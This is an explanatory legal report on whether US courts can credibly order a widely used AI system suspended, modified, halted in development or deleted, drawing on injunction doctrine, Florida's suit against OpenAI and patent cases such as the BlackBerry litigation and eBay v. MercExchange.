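# Whether courts can credibly order a widely used AI system to be shut down or modified

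## What a court can order an AI company to do, and what makes the order credible

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from developing new AI models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The injunction would bind OpenAI while the state's lawsuit against it continues.

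American judges have long issued orders of this kind against factories, phone makers, software companies and others. An AI system with millions of users is an awkward target because a judge deciding on an injunction weighs the interests at stake, including those of people who have come to depend on the product. Congress has passed no statute on stopping AI systems, so plaintiffs rely on general law in areas such as consumer protection, privacy and competition. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

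### Injunctions, stays and contempt

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, backed by punishment for disobedience. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case that FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court explained that a court issuing an injunction "tells someone what to do or not to do". That "someone" must be a person or a company, not software. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction covers the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anybody who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It probably doesn't cover someone unconnected to the company who copied the model before the order. The judge must also describe the forbidden or required act in reasonable detail in the order itself. "Make the chatbot safe" would be too vague,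 so somebody in the courtroom has to know enough about the system to draft a more specific order.

The kinds of injunction differ mainly in timing. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendant, initially for at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and lasts until the court decides the case. A permanent injunction comes after the court finds the defendant liable. Florida's "temporary injunction" comes before the court decides the case, and under *Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610* a judge can grant one without notice if sworn facts show immediate and irreparable injury. The company can then ask the judge to dissolve it and get a hearing within five days. According to a committee note in *Chapter IX · Special Proceedings*, the drafters rewrote the Florida rule in 1980 to resemble the federal one,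 so the two work similarly.

Under Rule 65, a plaintiff who asks for an early injunction must give security, a sum to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. The federal government is exempt. Florida also requires a bond, but the judge may excuse the state, according to a rule quoted in a Florida Supreme Court opinion on Justia. The security could be close to prohibitive for a private plaintiff who wants to suspend a service with millions of paying customers, though it is a minor matter in most lawsuits. The exemptions therefore give governments a real advantage.

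A company can also agree to an order. A company that settles with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and antitrust law, signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review (FTC, 2025). The agency takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty. A consent order is therefore enforceable, but it is weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a company that fought, since no judge has tested its terms in a contested case.

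A company that fights and loses will usually appeal and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. In *Nken* the Court left stays to the discretion of judges, who weigh the appeal's chances, the injury to each side and the public interest. With AI the stay may matter more than the appeal, because a model that is new when the trial judge rules could well be obsolete when the appeal ends. A company that kept the model running until then would give up very little if its appeal failed.

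A company that disobeys a court order can be held in civil or criminal contempt. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Contempt Power of the Federal Courts*, civil contempt is meant to coerce, and a person who refuses to comply can be jailed indefinitely. Criminal contempt punishes defiance, and a sentence of more than six months requires a jury unless the defendant waives it. If a party will not perform a specific act that a judgment requires, Rule 70 also lets the court appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. A judge might appoint an outside engineer to delete files, for example, but the engineer would need passwords and detailed explanations from the company that had refused to delete them.

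### Who can ask for one

Private parties, state attorneys general and federal agencies can all ask a court for an order. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state has sued OpenAI under Florida's consumer-protection act. The act allows "anyone aggrieved" by a violation to seek an injunction (Justia, *Other individual remedies*, 2010). The state may also seek one against anybody who has violated the act, is violating it or is likely to violate it.

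In a case that the state brings, the judge's powers include restricting a defendant's future activities, appointing a receiver (an outsider who takes charge of assets or a business) and dissolving the enterprise, according to the Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023). An injunction under the act takes effect "throughout the state", which leaves open how far a Florida judge's order could apply to offices and data centres elsewhere. OpenAI's case is before a state judge because a federal judge sent it back in September 2026, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

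The FTC can ask a federal district judge for a preliminary injunction while its own administrative case proceeds, if it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking a law it enforces or is about to. It can also get a permanent injunction "in proper cases."

### What there is to switch off

A service like ChatGPT has several parts, and an order can target any of them. The model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a very large file that anyone who has it can copy. To be used, the weights must run on servers, which are racks of specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. The developer also builds safeguards. Some are trained into the weights, and others are separate programs, called classifiers, that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Many people use a chatbot through its own app, but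 other businesses send requests to the same model from their own software. A hospital's note-taking tool or a bank's help desk may therefore fail when the model is shut off, and the people using it may never have known which model it relied on. The company also develops the next model, and it can stop that work without affecting the current service.

A court order can easily target the wrong part of an AI system. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which, as Perez explains, were one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. An injunction against "Fable 5" alone would have left the same weights running as Mythos 5.

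### The range of orders, from conditions to deletion

The mildest order restricts the company's conduct without changing the model. Florida's motion seeks some orders of this kind, which would require OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Adult users might notice an age check, a new warning, or no change at all. The company could reverse these changes the day a court lifted the order.

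An order to change the model or its safeguards goes further. Users would notice more refusals or a different tone (Florida also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person). Perez describes a close parallel in the federal safety regulator's 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. A developer can quickly reverse a change to a classifier. Retraining the model takes longer, but the company can reverse that too if it has kept the old weights.

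Suspension takes a service offline while the weights stay in storage. The best recent example came from the executive branch, not a court. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all its customers, Americans included, because, Perez writes, it could not sort its users by nationality. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the directive. Suspension is therefore reversible, in this case within three weeks, although customers do not recover the work they lost in the meantime. These customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the directive did not cover, but an order against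 a company's whole service would leave them needing another supplier.

A halt to development may well be harder on the company than a suspension, but users would hardly notice it at first. They would still have the current chatbot and would miss only the next version, months later. Walker and Lotz note that OpenAI itself had announced a pause in training its most capable models shortly before Florida filed. A court can lift a halt at any time, but the company cannot recover the months in which its competitors kept going. This matters when a court weighs the interests involved, because an order that is very hard on the defendant may do little harm to the public.

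Deletion of the weights is the most severe order on paper, and the only one that nobody can reverse once the last copy is gone. Users lose the service if the company has no other model to offer, though the company could train a replacement if it still had the data, the money and permission. The FTC has obtained model deletion by consent, for instance from the photo-app company Everalbum in 2021, where the check on compliance was the company's own sworn statement. Deletion changes nothing if a copy survives, and Perez sees verification as the central difficulty because weights can be copied quickly and an outsider cannot readily confirm that they are gone.

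### Four conditions for a credible order

The credibility of a court order affects a company's behaviour well before a judge issues it. A company that expects an order to be granted and to be effective has reason to fix its product or settle early, while one that expects it to fail can wait. Credibility depends on four conditions.

A court would first have to grant the order. Judges have equitable discretion over injunctions, so they can refuse or reshape one after weighing the interests involved, even if the plaintiff has a strong case. The order would then have to survive a request for a stay, followed by the appeal.

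Third, the company would have to obey, and outsiders would have to be able to tell. Evasive compliance is a more likely problem than outright defiance. Perez gives the example of Apple, which a judge ordered, in a suit by the games company Epic, to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the judge found Apple had designed to deter users. The judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding while narrowing the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a party can be held in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text does not mention the conduct. The answer matters a lot for AI because nobody can list in advance every way a model might misbehave. An AI company's violation could also be harder to detect than Apple's, because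 anyone with a phone could see the warning screen, while a spare copy of a model's weights would be hidden from outsiders.

Fourth, obeying the order would have to stop the harm, and other branches of government would have to be unable to undo the order. The harm may continue if the company does not control every copy of the system. The extreme case is an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw because anyone can download its weights. Perez uses *Hornbeck*, a case about oil drilling, to show how another branch can get around an order. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a judge blocked the halt. The department withdrew the measure and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the first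 measure. The government in *Hornbeck* wanted to keep a halt in place, but one that wanted an AI system kept running might try the same manoeuvre against a shutdown order.

All four conditions have to hold together, so their probabilities multiply:

P(order works) = P(granted) × P(survives, if granted) × P(obeyed, if it survives) × P(harm stops, if obeyed)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that a court grants an order to suspend a chatbot, a 70% chance that the order survives, an 80% chance that the company obeys, and a 70% chance that obedience stops the harm. Although each step is more likely than not, the chance that all four succeed is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the order fails roughly three times out of four.

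Asking for a milder order does not necessarily help. Suppose an order to add a new warning label has a 90% chance at each of the first three steps but only a 40% chance of stopping the harm. Its overall chance of success is about 0.29, hardly better than the suspension's, even though the plaintiff would very probably win in court. The steps also influence one another. A judge who doubts that anyone could check compliance, or who expects users to move to a similar model, has a reason to refuse the order.

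## How judges weigh harm to people who depend on the defendant

A judge deciding whether to stop a product focuses mostly on the two sides in the lawsuit. The judge considers harm to the product's users mainly under the public interest, the last factor in both of the tests that federal judges apply to such orders.

### The two tests

The Supreme Court set out the test for a permanent injunction in *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006), a patent case. A plaintiff who has won must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury and that money damages would not make up for it. It must also show that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction, and that the public interest "would not be disserved" by one.

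For a preliminary injunction, judges follow the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar. Because the case has not been decided yet, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities (much the same thing as the balance of hardships) favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

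Suppose a judge is considering whether to suspend a chatbot. The company's lost subscriptions count in the balance of hardships. A clinic that writes its patient notes with the chatbot is not a party, so its losses count under the public interest. The company's lawyers will probably present the evidence on both, and they have an incentive to describe the clinic as helpless without the product. The public interest can also favour the plaintiff, because the people a chatbot harms are members of the public.

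A judge who skips over these effects risks reversal. In *Winter*, the trial judge covered the equities and the public interest in one long sentence, which the Supreme Court criticised as cursory. The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's predicted losses as speculative, but the justices disagreed because predictions about an untried order are almost always speculative. An AI company would surely quote that passage. However, the Court was deferring to senior officers on military training, and a software executive's forecast about customers would probably carry less weight. Testimony from a defence agency that uses the model might carry more weight than the executive's forecast.

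In *eBay*, the Supreme Court also rejected general rules for granting or refusing injunctions. The trial judge had leaned towards a rule that patent owners who only license their patents cannot get injunctions, and the appeals court had applied a rule that patent owners who win their case nearly always can. The Supreme Court left the decision to the trial judge's discretion, which appeals courts review only for abuse. So neither a product's popularity nor a proven violation automatically decides whether a court orders a shutdown.

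Government agencies may have an easier time. According to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law-review article on orders to destroy AI models, the FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm, though it could lose that advantage. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* that the federal labor board must satisfy all four *Winter* factors to get a preliminary injunction (SCOTUSblog, 2024). The two agencies sue under different statutes, but a company fighting the FTC would probably argue that the FTC must meet the same test.

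### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner turned the preliminary test into algebra in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge who rules before trial can make two mistakes: refusing an order to a plaintiff who later wins, or granting one to a plaintiff who later loses. Posner's idea was to choose whichever course has the lower expected cost of error. The judge should grant the injunction only if

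P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the probability that the plaintiff wins at trial. H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. A loss that a later award of money would fully repair doesn't count toward either H.

Suppose a group of patients sues an AI company because its model sometimes reveals medical records from its training data, and they ask a judge to suspend the model until the trial. They have a 70% chance of winning. Waiting would do them $40 million of irreparable harm, while a suspension would cost the company $60 million that it could never recover. The judge multiplies each side's harm by its chance of winning, which gives $28 million for the patients (0.7 × 40) and $18 million for the company (0.3 × 60). The patients' figure is larger,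 so the judge suspends the model.

Posner treated the public interest as harm to third parties, which the judge adds to one side or the other. Suppose the model has two million users and each would lose $50 worth of work. That adds $100 million to the right side, and the judge now refuses the order. Suppose the model also leaks the records of other patients who have not sued. If their harm comes to $80 million, the judge adds it to the left side and grants the order after all.

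| Harms counted ($ million) | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of wrongly granting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients who sued and the company | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | Grant |
| The same, plus users | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.3 × 160 = 48 | Refuse |
| The same, plus users and other patients | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 0.3 × 160 = 48 | Grant |

Surprisingly little dependence reverses the first result. The judge refuses once the users' combined losses pass about $33 million, or $17 each. With 200 million users, a loss of 17 cents each would be enough.

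This rules out an order against a very popular service only if the harm stays the same size as the service grows. Suppose instead that a chatbot harms its own users by an average of h dollars each, and that losing it would cost them an average of c dollars each. Leaving aside the company's own losses, the condition for N users is P × N × h > (1 − P) × N × c. N cancels out, so the number of users makes no difference.

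No judge will have numbers this exact. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented, complained that the majority never assigned values to its variables, and he doubted that anyone could. Posner conceded that judges usually cannot quantify these factors and wrote that he was not offering a new legal standard. He upheld the injunction without putting a dollar figure on the distributor's harm. The formula still helps show which facts matter. If users could move to a rival chatbot in an afternoon, the $50 in the example might shrink to $5, and the users' losses would no longer be enough to defeat the order. The figure would tend to rise as people built more of their work around the service.

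### Disproportionate hardship, and the defendant who knew

Posner's formula can't be used after the trial. Once the plaintiff has won, P is 1 and the right side is zero, so every winner would get an injunction, a rule the Supreme Court rejected in *eBay*. Judges instead compare the hardships directly. A losing defendant can still argue that an injunction would hurt it far more than the violation hurts the plaintiff, and that it should be allowed to pay damages and continue its conduct.

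Wilf-Townsend traces this defence to disputes over buildings. When a landowner discovers that part of a large new building stands on a neighbour's land, courts usually let it stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know. They may then in effect force the neighbour to sell the strip beneath it. A similar rule applies to someone who mistakenly takes another person's lumber and makes something out of it. The maker often keeps the object and pays only for the wood.

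He sees a rough parallel in a large model trained on data that other firms collected. Suppose a small and not very valuable part of the data turns out to be unlawful, the developer had no reason to suspect it, and retraining would be extremely expensive. If keeping the model would also do the plaintiff little harm, the balance weighs strongly against deletion. Otherwise the owner of a 500-word blog post could threaten a company's main asset and demand a payment far larger than any injury. Justice Anthony Kennedy worried similarly in *eBay* about firms that use the threat of an injunction to charge exorbitant fees for patents on minor components.

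Judges start out leaning against the defendant because it has broken the law, so the hardship defence will fail if the defendant's hardship is only slightly greater than the plaintiff's. What the defendant knew matters even more. Courts are much more willing to issue an injunction against somebody who knowingly built on another person's property, and they may award the improved property to the owner.

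How far this limit applies to a developer who was warned before release probably depends on what the warning said. If a publisher sends a list of pirated books in the training data and the developer trains on them anyway, the developer is much like a builder who has read the land survey and keeps building. A company that repeatedly discovers the same violation is in a similar position. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon found several times over several years that it had not deleted Alexa users' location data on request, and it failed to fix the problem each time.

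The case is harder when a developer's own testers report that its model sometimes encourages self-harm and its executives release it anyway. The executives knew about the danger, but wilfulness in the strict sense means disregarding a known legal duty, and they may have honestly believed that the release was lawful. Wilf-Townsend would count good faith in the developer's favour where the law is unsettled. A judge might well still hold the ignored test result against the company, particularly if a fix was available. A general public warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic would probably count for much less, because it doesn't identify a particular model or a legal duty.

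Even clear proof of knowledge has a limited effect, because it weakens only the company's claim to sympathy. A builder bears most of the loss when a court orders a building torn down, but much of the loss from shutting down a chatbot falls on users who did nothing wrong. If the evidence of knowledge in the second row of the table were so strong that the judge ignored the company's $60 million altogether, the users' $100 million would remain, and 0.3 × 100 = 30 would still be slightly more than 28. The judge would therefore refuse the order, and the company would escape the consequences of a deliberate wrong because the order would harm its innocent customers.

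### Harm that has not happened yet

Plaintiffs do not have to wait until a product has hurt them. In the stapler case, the Seventh Circuit asked whether a loss was impending and whether damages could make up for it later, not whether the distributor had already lost sales. But the Supreme Court held in *Winter* that irreparable harm must be likely. It rejected as too lenient the lower courts' view that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of such harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, favouring a sliding scale on which a very strong case could make up for a lower probability of harm.

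The difference is large for claims about catastrophic risk. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of helping somebody cause $1 trillion of damage before the trial, and suspending it until then would cost $2 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the cost of the suspension. A planner weighing costs and benefits would suspend the model, but under *Winter* a 1% chance of harm is not "likely", so the plaintiff would probably lose before the judge compared the two amounts.

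Irreparability would be easy to show, since no company could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. (The distributor's loss in the stapler case was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent.) The probability of such a disaster would be harder to establish, because experts disagree about it enormously and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

One remark in *Winter* might help a plaintiff challenge the release of a much more capable model, but probably not much unless there is a legal duty to study the model. The Court thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting a new kind of activity with "completely unknown effects on the environment", and a lawyer could argue that the release is that kind of activity. However, the environmental groups in *Winter* sued under a statute that requires agencies to study the effects of their projects, so a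 lack of information was part of the harm that Congress wanted to prevent. A plaintiff may do better to prove a smaller harm that is already happening and raise the larger danger when arguing the public interest.

In federal court, a plaintiff also needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury of its own that the defendant causes and that the order would probably relieve. A past injury may not be enough for an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A person who stopped using a chatbot after it misled them could have the same problem.

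Catastrophic risk creates the opposite difficulty, because it threatens everybody. In 1923 the Court refused preventive relief to people who suffer "in some indefinite way in common with people generally". But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) it allowed a state to sue over climate change, partly because the rising sea was already taking the state's coastline. A state suing over AI would need to show a comparable harm of its own. It might do better in its own courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and under an act like Florida's, which covers likely violations. It would still have to prove a consumer-protection violation, which a danger to humanity may not be.

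### How broad the order can be

A plaintiff who gets this far must still propose an order with specific terms, as Rule 65 requires. This is difficult for AI models because their behaviour is partly a matter of chance. An order that a chatbot must never reveal a patient's records sounds specific, but a company could add filters and retrain the model in good faith and still see an occasional leak. Wilf-Townsend expects that judges may have to develop standards that tolerate imperfect compliance. An order to switch the model off by Friday would be far easier to draft and enforce. But courts are also supposed to grant relief no broader than necessary to cure the harm, and a workable filter would usually be narrower than a shutdown.

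The security bond also affects the weighing. In the stapler case the distributor posted $5 million, and the Seventh Circuit explained that this capped what the manufacturer could recover if the injunction proved wrong. The manufacturer would still have had to prove its losses. A bond that fully covers a defendant's losses makes them reparable, so in principle they no longer count in Posner's formula. The bond does not protect users, because Rule 65 requires security only for the parties. In the patients' case, a $60 million bond would have the same effect as ignoring the company's losses, and the judge would still refuse the order because of the harm to users. When a government is exempt from posting a bond, the judge weighs the company's losses along with the harm to users, which strengthens the company's hardship argument.

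Courts are also limited in whom their orders may protect. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), three federal judges had blocked a presidential order on birthright citizenship from being applied to anyone in the country. The Supreme Court held that federal judges probably have no power to issue such "universal" injunctions, and it limited the judges' orders to what would give each plaintiff complete relief. Justice Amy Coney Barrett illustrated complete relief with the example of a woman who plays loud music all night. If one neighbour sues, the court can only help him by making her turn the music down, which also helps everyone else on the street. The court may do this because the benefit to the others is incidental, and only the neighbour who sued can enforce the order.

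Whether one plaintiff could get an AI model shut down for everybody depends on whether the company can stop the harm to that plaintiff without affecting other users. Often it can. If a chatbot harms a teenager who talks to it, the company can block the teenager's account, although the teenager may open another. If it spreads lies about a named person, the company can filter answers about that person, a change few other users would notice.

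If strangers use the model to break into the plaintiff's computers, blocking the plaintiff's account would not stop them. The company would have to change the model or its safeguards for everyone, or switch it off, and *CASA* would probably not prevent a court from ordering this. The Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that for some injuries, such as those from racially gerrymandered voting maps, it is nearly impossible to limit relief to the plaintiff.

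A single plaintiff whose computers were hacked could ask for a shutdown but would probably not get one. A judge can grant no more than complete relief and may grant less, and the plaintiff's harm would have to outweigh the losses of millions of users. The judge could also consider harm to other victims as part of the public interest, but somebody would have to prove it. A class action would help because it brings many victims into the case as parties. It also binds all of them if they lose, so a defeat could end the claims of people who never took part. Wilf-Townsend favours this kind of lawsuit where a model slightly harms a great many people.

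*CASA* concerned orders against government officials, although its example of the noisy neighbour suggests that the reasoning also covers private defendants. The Court was interpreting the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts their authority over injunctions. Under that act, a federal remedy needs some counterpart from the founding era, and an AI company could argue that an order to delete a model has none. The decision does not bind state judges on their own powers, so OpenAI cannot simply rely on it in Florida's state court. The legal scholar Asaf Raz contrasts the federal approach with that of state courts, most prominently Delaware's, which use their powers more flexibly to deal with unforeseen situations.

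A state that sues on behalf of its residents may also have trouble justifying an order that reaches people elsewhere, even though a federal judge can order a company before the court to act anywhere, as a footnote in *CASA* confirms. Florida could ask OpenAI to block users in Florida, though the block would be imperfect. A halt on development could not be limited to Florida, because it would stop OpenAI from training its next model for users everywhere. The states in *CASA* similarly argued that an injunction covering only some states would not work because families move across state lines. The Supreme Court declined to rule on that argument and left it to the lower courts.

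## Patent cases: BlackBerry, Microsoft Word and injunctions with a delay

Patent owners have often asked American judges to block popular technology. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, so a company that loses a patent trial may have to withdraw a product that millions of people use. The harm in these cases is commercial, so they are an imperfect guide to cases in which a chatbot injures people, but the arguments about how an order would affect users are much the same.

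### The BlackBerry case

In 2001 NTP, a small Virginia company, sued Research in Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, a handheld device for reading email. NTP made no products. It existed to hold the patents of the inventor Thomas Campana, according to Pizzi, a lawyer writing in the *New York Law Journal* in March 2006.

At the 2002 trial, RIM tried to show that others had sent wireless email before Campana, but its demonstration used files from 1994, which were too recent to prove this. The judge told the jury to ignore the demonstration. The jury found that RIM had wilfully infringed the patents and awarded $23.1 million, Kevin Anderson, one of NTP's lawyers, recalled in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Blackberry Lawsuit Leads to Big Bucks for Small-Time Company*. He said NTP had been willing to sell RIM the patents for $50 million around the time of the trial,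 but RIM never replied to its offers.

In August 2003 Judge James Spencer entered a judgment of $53.7 million, including interest and legal fees, and prohibited the sale and use of BlackBerrys in the United States. He stayed the injunction in the same ruling because of the public's "demonstrated and increasing use" of the service. *The BlackBerry Case*, which quotes this phrase, is an openly partisan article by Ebner, who was one of RIM's lawyers. Anderson said NTP had never expected a judge to shut down a company's main product before the company could appeal. NTP had therefore proposed that RIM pay royalties into an escrow account in the meantime.

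During the appeal, the number of BlackBerry users grew from about 300,000 to 4 million, and every new customer strengthened Judge Spencer's reason for the stay. The delay did not hurt NTP much because the escrow account grew too, but a plaintiff who wanted the product gone would have been worse off at the end of the appeal than at the beginning.

RIM argued on appeal that American patent law did not reach its service, because every email passed through a relay in Ontario. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears all patent appeals, largely rejected this in 2005. It held that customers used the system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there. An AI company that moved its servers abroad could expect a similar ruling in a patent case of this type. The Federal Circuit still cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Judge Spencer, because it disagreed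 with him about the meaning of one term in the patents.

By then the federal government had become worried about its own BlackBerrys, although the law already protected them. Under section 1498(a) of title 28 of the US Code, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without permission can claim compensation from the government but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The same protection covers contractors who act with the government's consent.

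The Justice Department intervened because it doubted that RIM could cut off everyone else without cutting off government users. RIM would have needed a list of them, and no single agency bought BlackBerrys for the whole government. The department warned that it might have to inventory every agency, including Congress and the courts. NTP agreed to exempt federal, state and local governments and emergency workers, but that made the list longer. Ebner estimated that it would include more than a million people, who accounted for perhaps a third of American BlackBerry use. Anderson put the government's share of RIM's business at about 10%. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not sort its users by nationality and switched off two models for everybody.

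The government supported RIM partly because of good marketing. Pizzi writes that RIM gave away thousands of handsets to members of Congress and other officials in the late 1990s. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, which may eventually win them similar support. But they would not always get the same legal protection, because Section 1498 covers patents and copyright but not consumer protection or privacy.

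RIM also filed about twenty declarations from hospitals, companies and public bodies that relied on the BlackBerry, and it cited a study that put the cost of a shutdown at up to $25 billion. At the same time, it told the public it had a workaround, a redesign that would keep the service running without infringing the patents. NTP pointed out that these claims were hard to reconcile, because an injunction would do customers little harm if the workaround was good, and RIM was giving them false comfort if it was bad. A company would have the same trouble if it told investors it could easily replace its AI model and then told a judge that its users could not manage without it.

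NTP proposed giving commercial users 30 days to find another service. After listening for more than three hours at a hearing on 24 February 2006, Judge Spencer said he was surprised that the companies had left him what was "really a business decision", and warned that any solution he imposed would be imperfect. He did not say what he would order. Pizzi thought Spencer would probably have issued some kind of injunction, perhaps one that covered only future sales.

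RIM settled a week later for $612.5 million, about twelve times what NTP had once been willing to accept. JURIST's *BlackBerry saved by RIM patent settlement with NTP* reports that an earlier settlement for $450 million had collapsed. The price suggests that RIM did not fully trust its workaround. It also suggests that users' dependence on a product can make an injunction less likely but increase what a company will pay to avoid one.

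RIM had asked the court four times to pause the lawsuit, according to FindLaw, most recently so that the patent office could finish reviewing NTP's patents. Judge Spencer refused. The patent office later found essentially all the claims in the five patents invalid, although NTP appealed. RIM had paid $612.5 million under threat of an injunction that never took effect, and it could not get the money back because the settlement did not provide for the patents being found invalid (IEEE Spectrum's *RIM v. NTP, Yet Again* calls this an irony).

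### eBay and the end of the automatic injunction

RIM's position was weak partly because of the Federal Circuit's general rule that patent owners who won their cases should normally get an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *eBay v. MercExchange* on 15 May 2006, ten weeks after the settlement.

MercExchange owned a patent on a method of selling goods online and tried to license it to eBay. The talks failed, and MercExchange sued. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent, but the trial judge refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision. The Supreme Court then told the trial judge to reconsider under the ordinary four-part test, without saying whether MercExchange should get the injunction.

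All nine justices agreed on this, but they differed about what would happen next. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two colleagues, noted that courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases since the early nineteenth century, and he evidently expected that to continue. Justice Kennedy, joined by three colleagues, thought modern cases were often different because some firms now held patents only to collect fees. When such a firm used a patent on a small component as leverage, he wrote, damages might well be enough and an injunction might not serve the public interest.

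In 2007 the trial judge refused the injunction again, for reasons close to Kennedy's. MercExchange had always been willing to license its patents, so the judge concluded that money would fully compensate it (Seaman 2016, *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*). The jury had found eBay's infringement wilful, but that did not change the result. The two sides settled in 2008, when eBay bought the patent.

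Ebner argues that Judge Spencer should have waited for this decision, which would have required him to refuse NTP an injunction. He is probably right about the result, since NTP, like MercExchange, made no products and wanted to be paid.

To measure what judges did after *eBay*, Seaman collected 218 rulings from May 2006 to December 2013 in which a patent owner had won and asked for a permanent injunction, and the other side opposed it. Judges granted 72.5% of the requests, compared with about 95% before *eBay*. The rate depended heavily on who was asking, and Seaman separates "patent assertion entities", firms that make their money from licensing and lawsuits, from other patent owners.

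| Group | Contested requests | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| All patent owners | 218 | 72.5% |
| Patent assertion entities | 25 | 16% |
| All other patent owners | 193 | 80% |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 25 | 92% |
| Software patents | 36 | 53% |

The low grant rate for software may partly reflect the number of patented parts in a typical program. An earlier FTC report, which Seaman cites, found that judges granted 87% of injunction requests when the two sides competed and 25% when they did not. Injunctions were also fairly secure on appeal, because the Federal Circuit upheld grants more often than refusals in the years after *eBay*.

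These rates leave out patent owners who never asked because they expected to lose. Acri (2024), in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, tried to account for them using data on cases filed from 2000 to 2023. She found that among companies that make products, requests for permanent injunctions fell by 65.0% and grants by 66.7%. Among owners that do not make products, requests fell by 87.4% and grants by 91.2%. Judges granted product-making companies 198 of their 217 requests before *eBay* (91%) and 249 of 280 afterwards (89%). Their success rate barely changed, so nearly all of the decline in grants to them came from companies that did not ask.

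Acri's estimates are probably too high as a measure of *eBay*'s effect. Requests for preliminary injunctions, which the ruling did not directly address, also fell by about half in her data. She compares requests with all the patent cases filed, and a 2011 law inflated that total by making plaintiffs split large lawsuits into several smaller ones. Her figures for owners that make no products rest on very few requests, and she lists 17 of these after *eBay* but outcomes for only eight. The Hudson Institute's Forum for Intellectual Property helped to pay for the study. Patent Progress' *Much Ado About Injunctions* (2019) found a much smaller change by looking only at contested cases that the patent owner won. In those, the share with a request fell from 56.3% to 43.0%. (Patent Progress belongs to a trade association for technology companies, which are frequent defendants.)

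### Two orders against Microsoft

None of these studies looks separately at products that a large part of the public uses. Judge Leonard Davis of the Eastern District of Texas decided two cases against Microsoft that involved such products.

The first plaintiff, z4 Technologies, owned patents on product activation, the online check that a copy of a program is legitimate. A jury found that Windows and Office infringed them and awarded $115 million. z4 then asked the judge to make Microsoft turn off its activation servers and redesign both products. He refused in June 2006, a month after *eBay*. He reasoned that money would be enough to compensate z4, because Microsoft's infringement did not stop it from selling or licensing its technology to others. On the public interest, he cited the public's "undisputed and enormous reliance" on Windows and Office. He wrote that nobody could determine how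 a redesign would affect their availability, but even a minor disruption would probably affect the public. He knew of no harm to the public from refusing the order.

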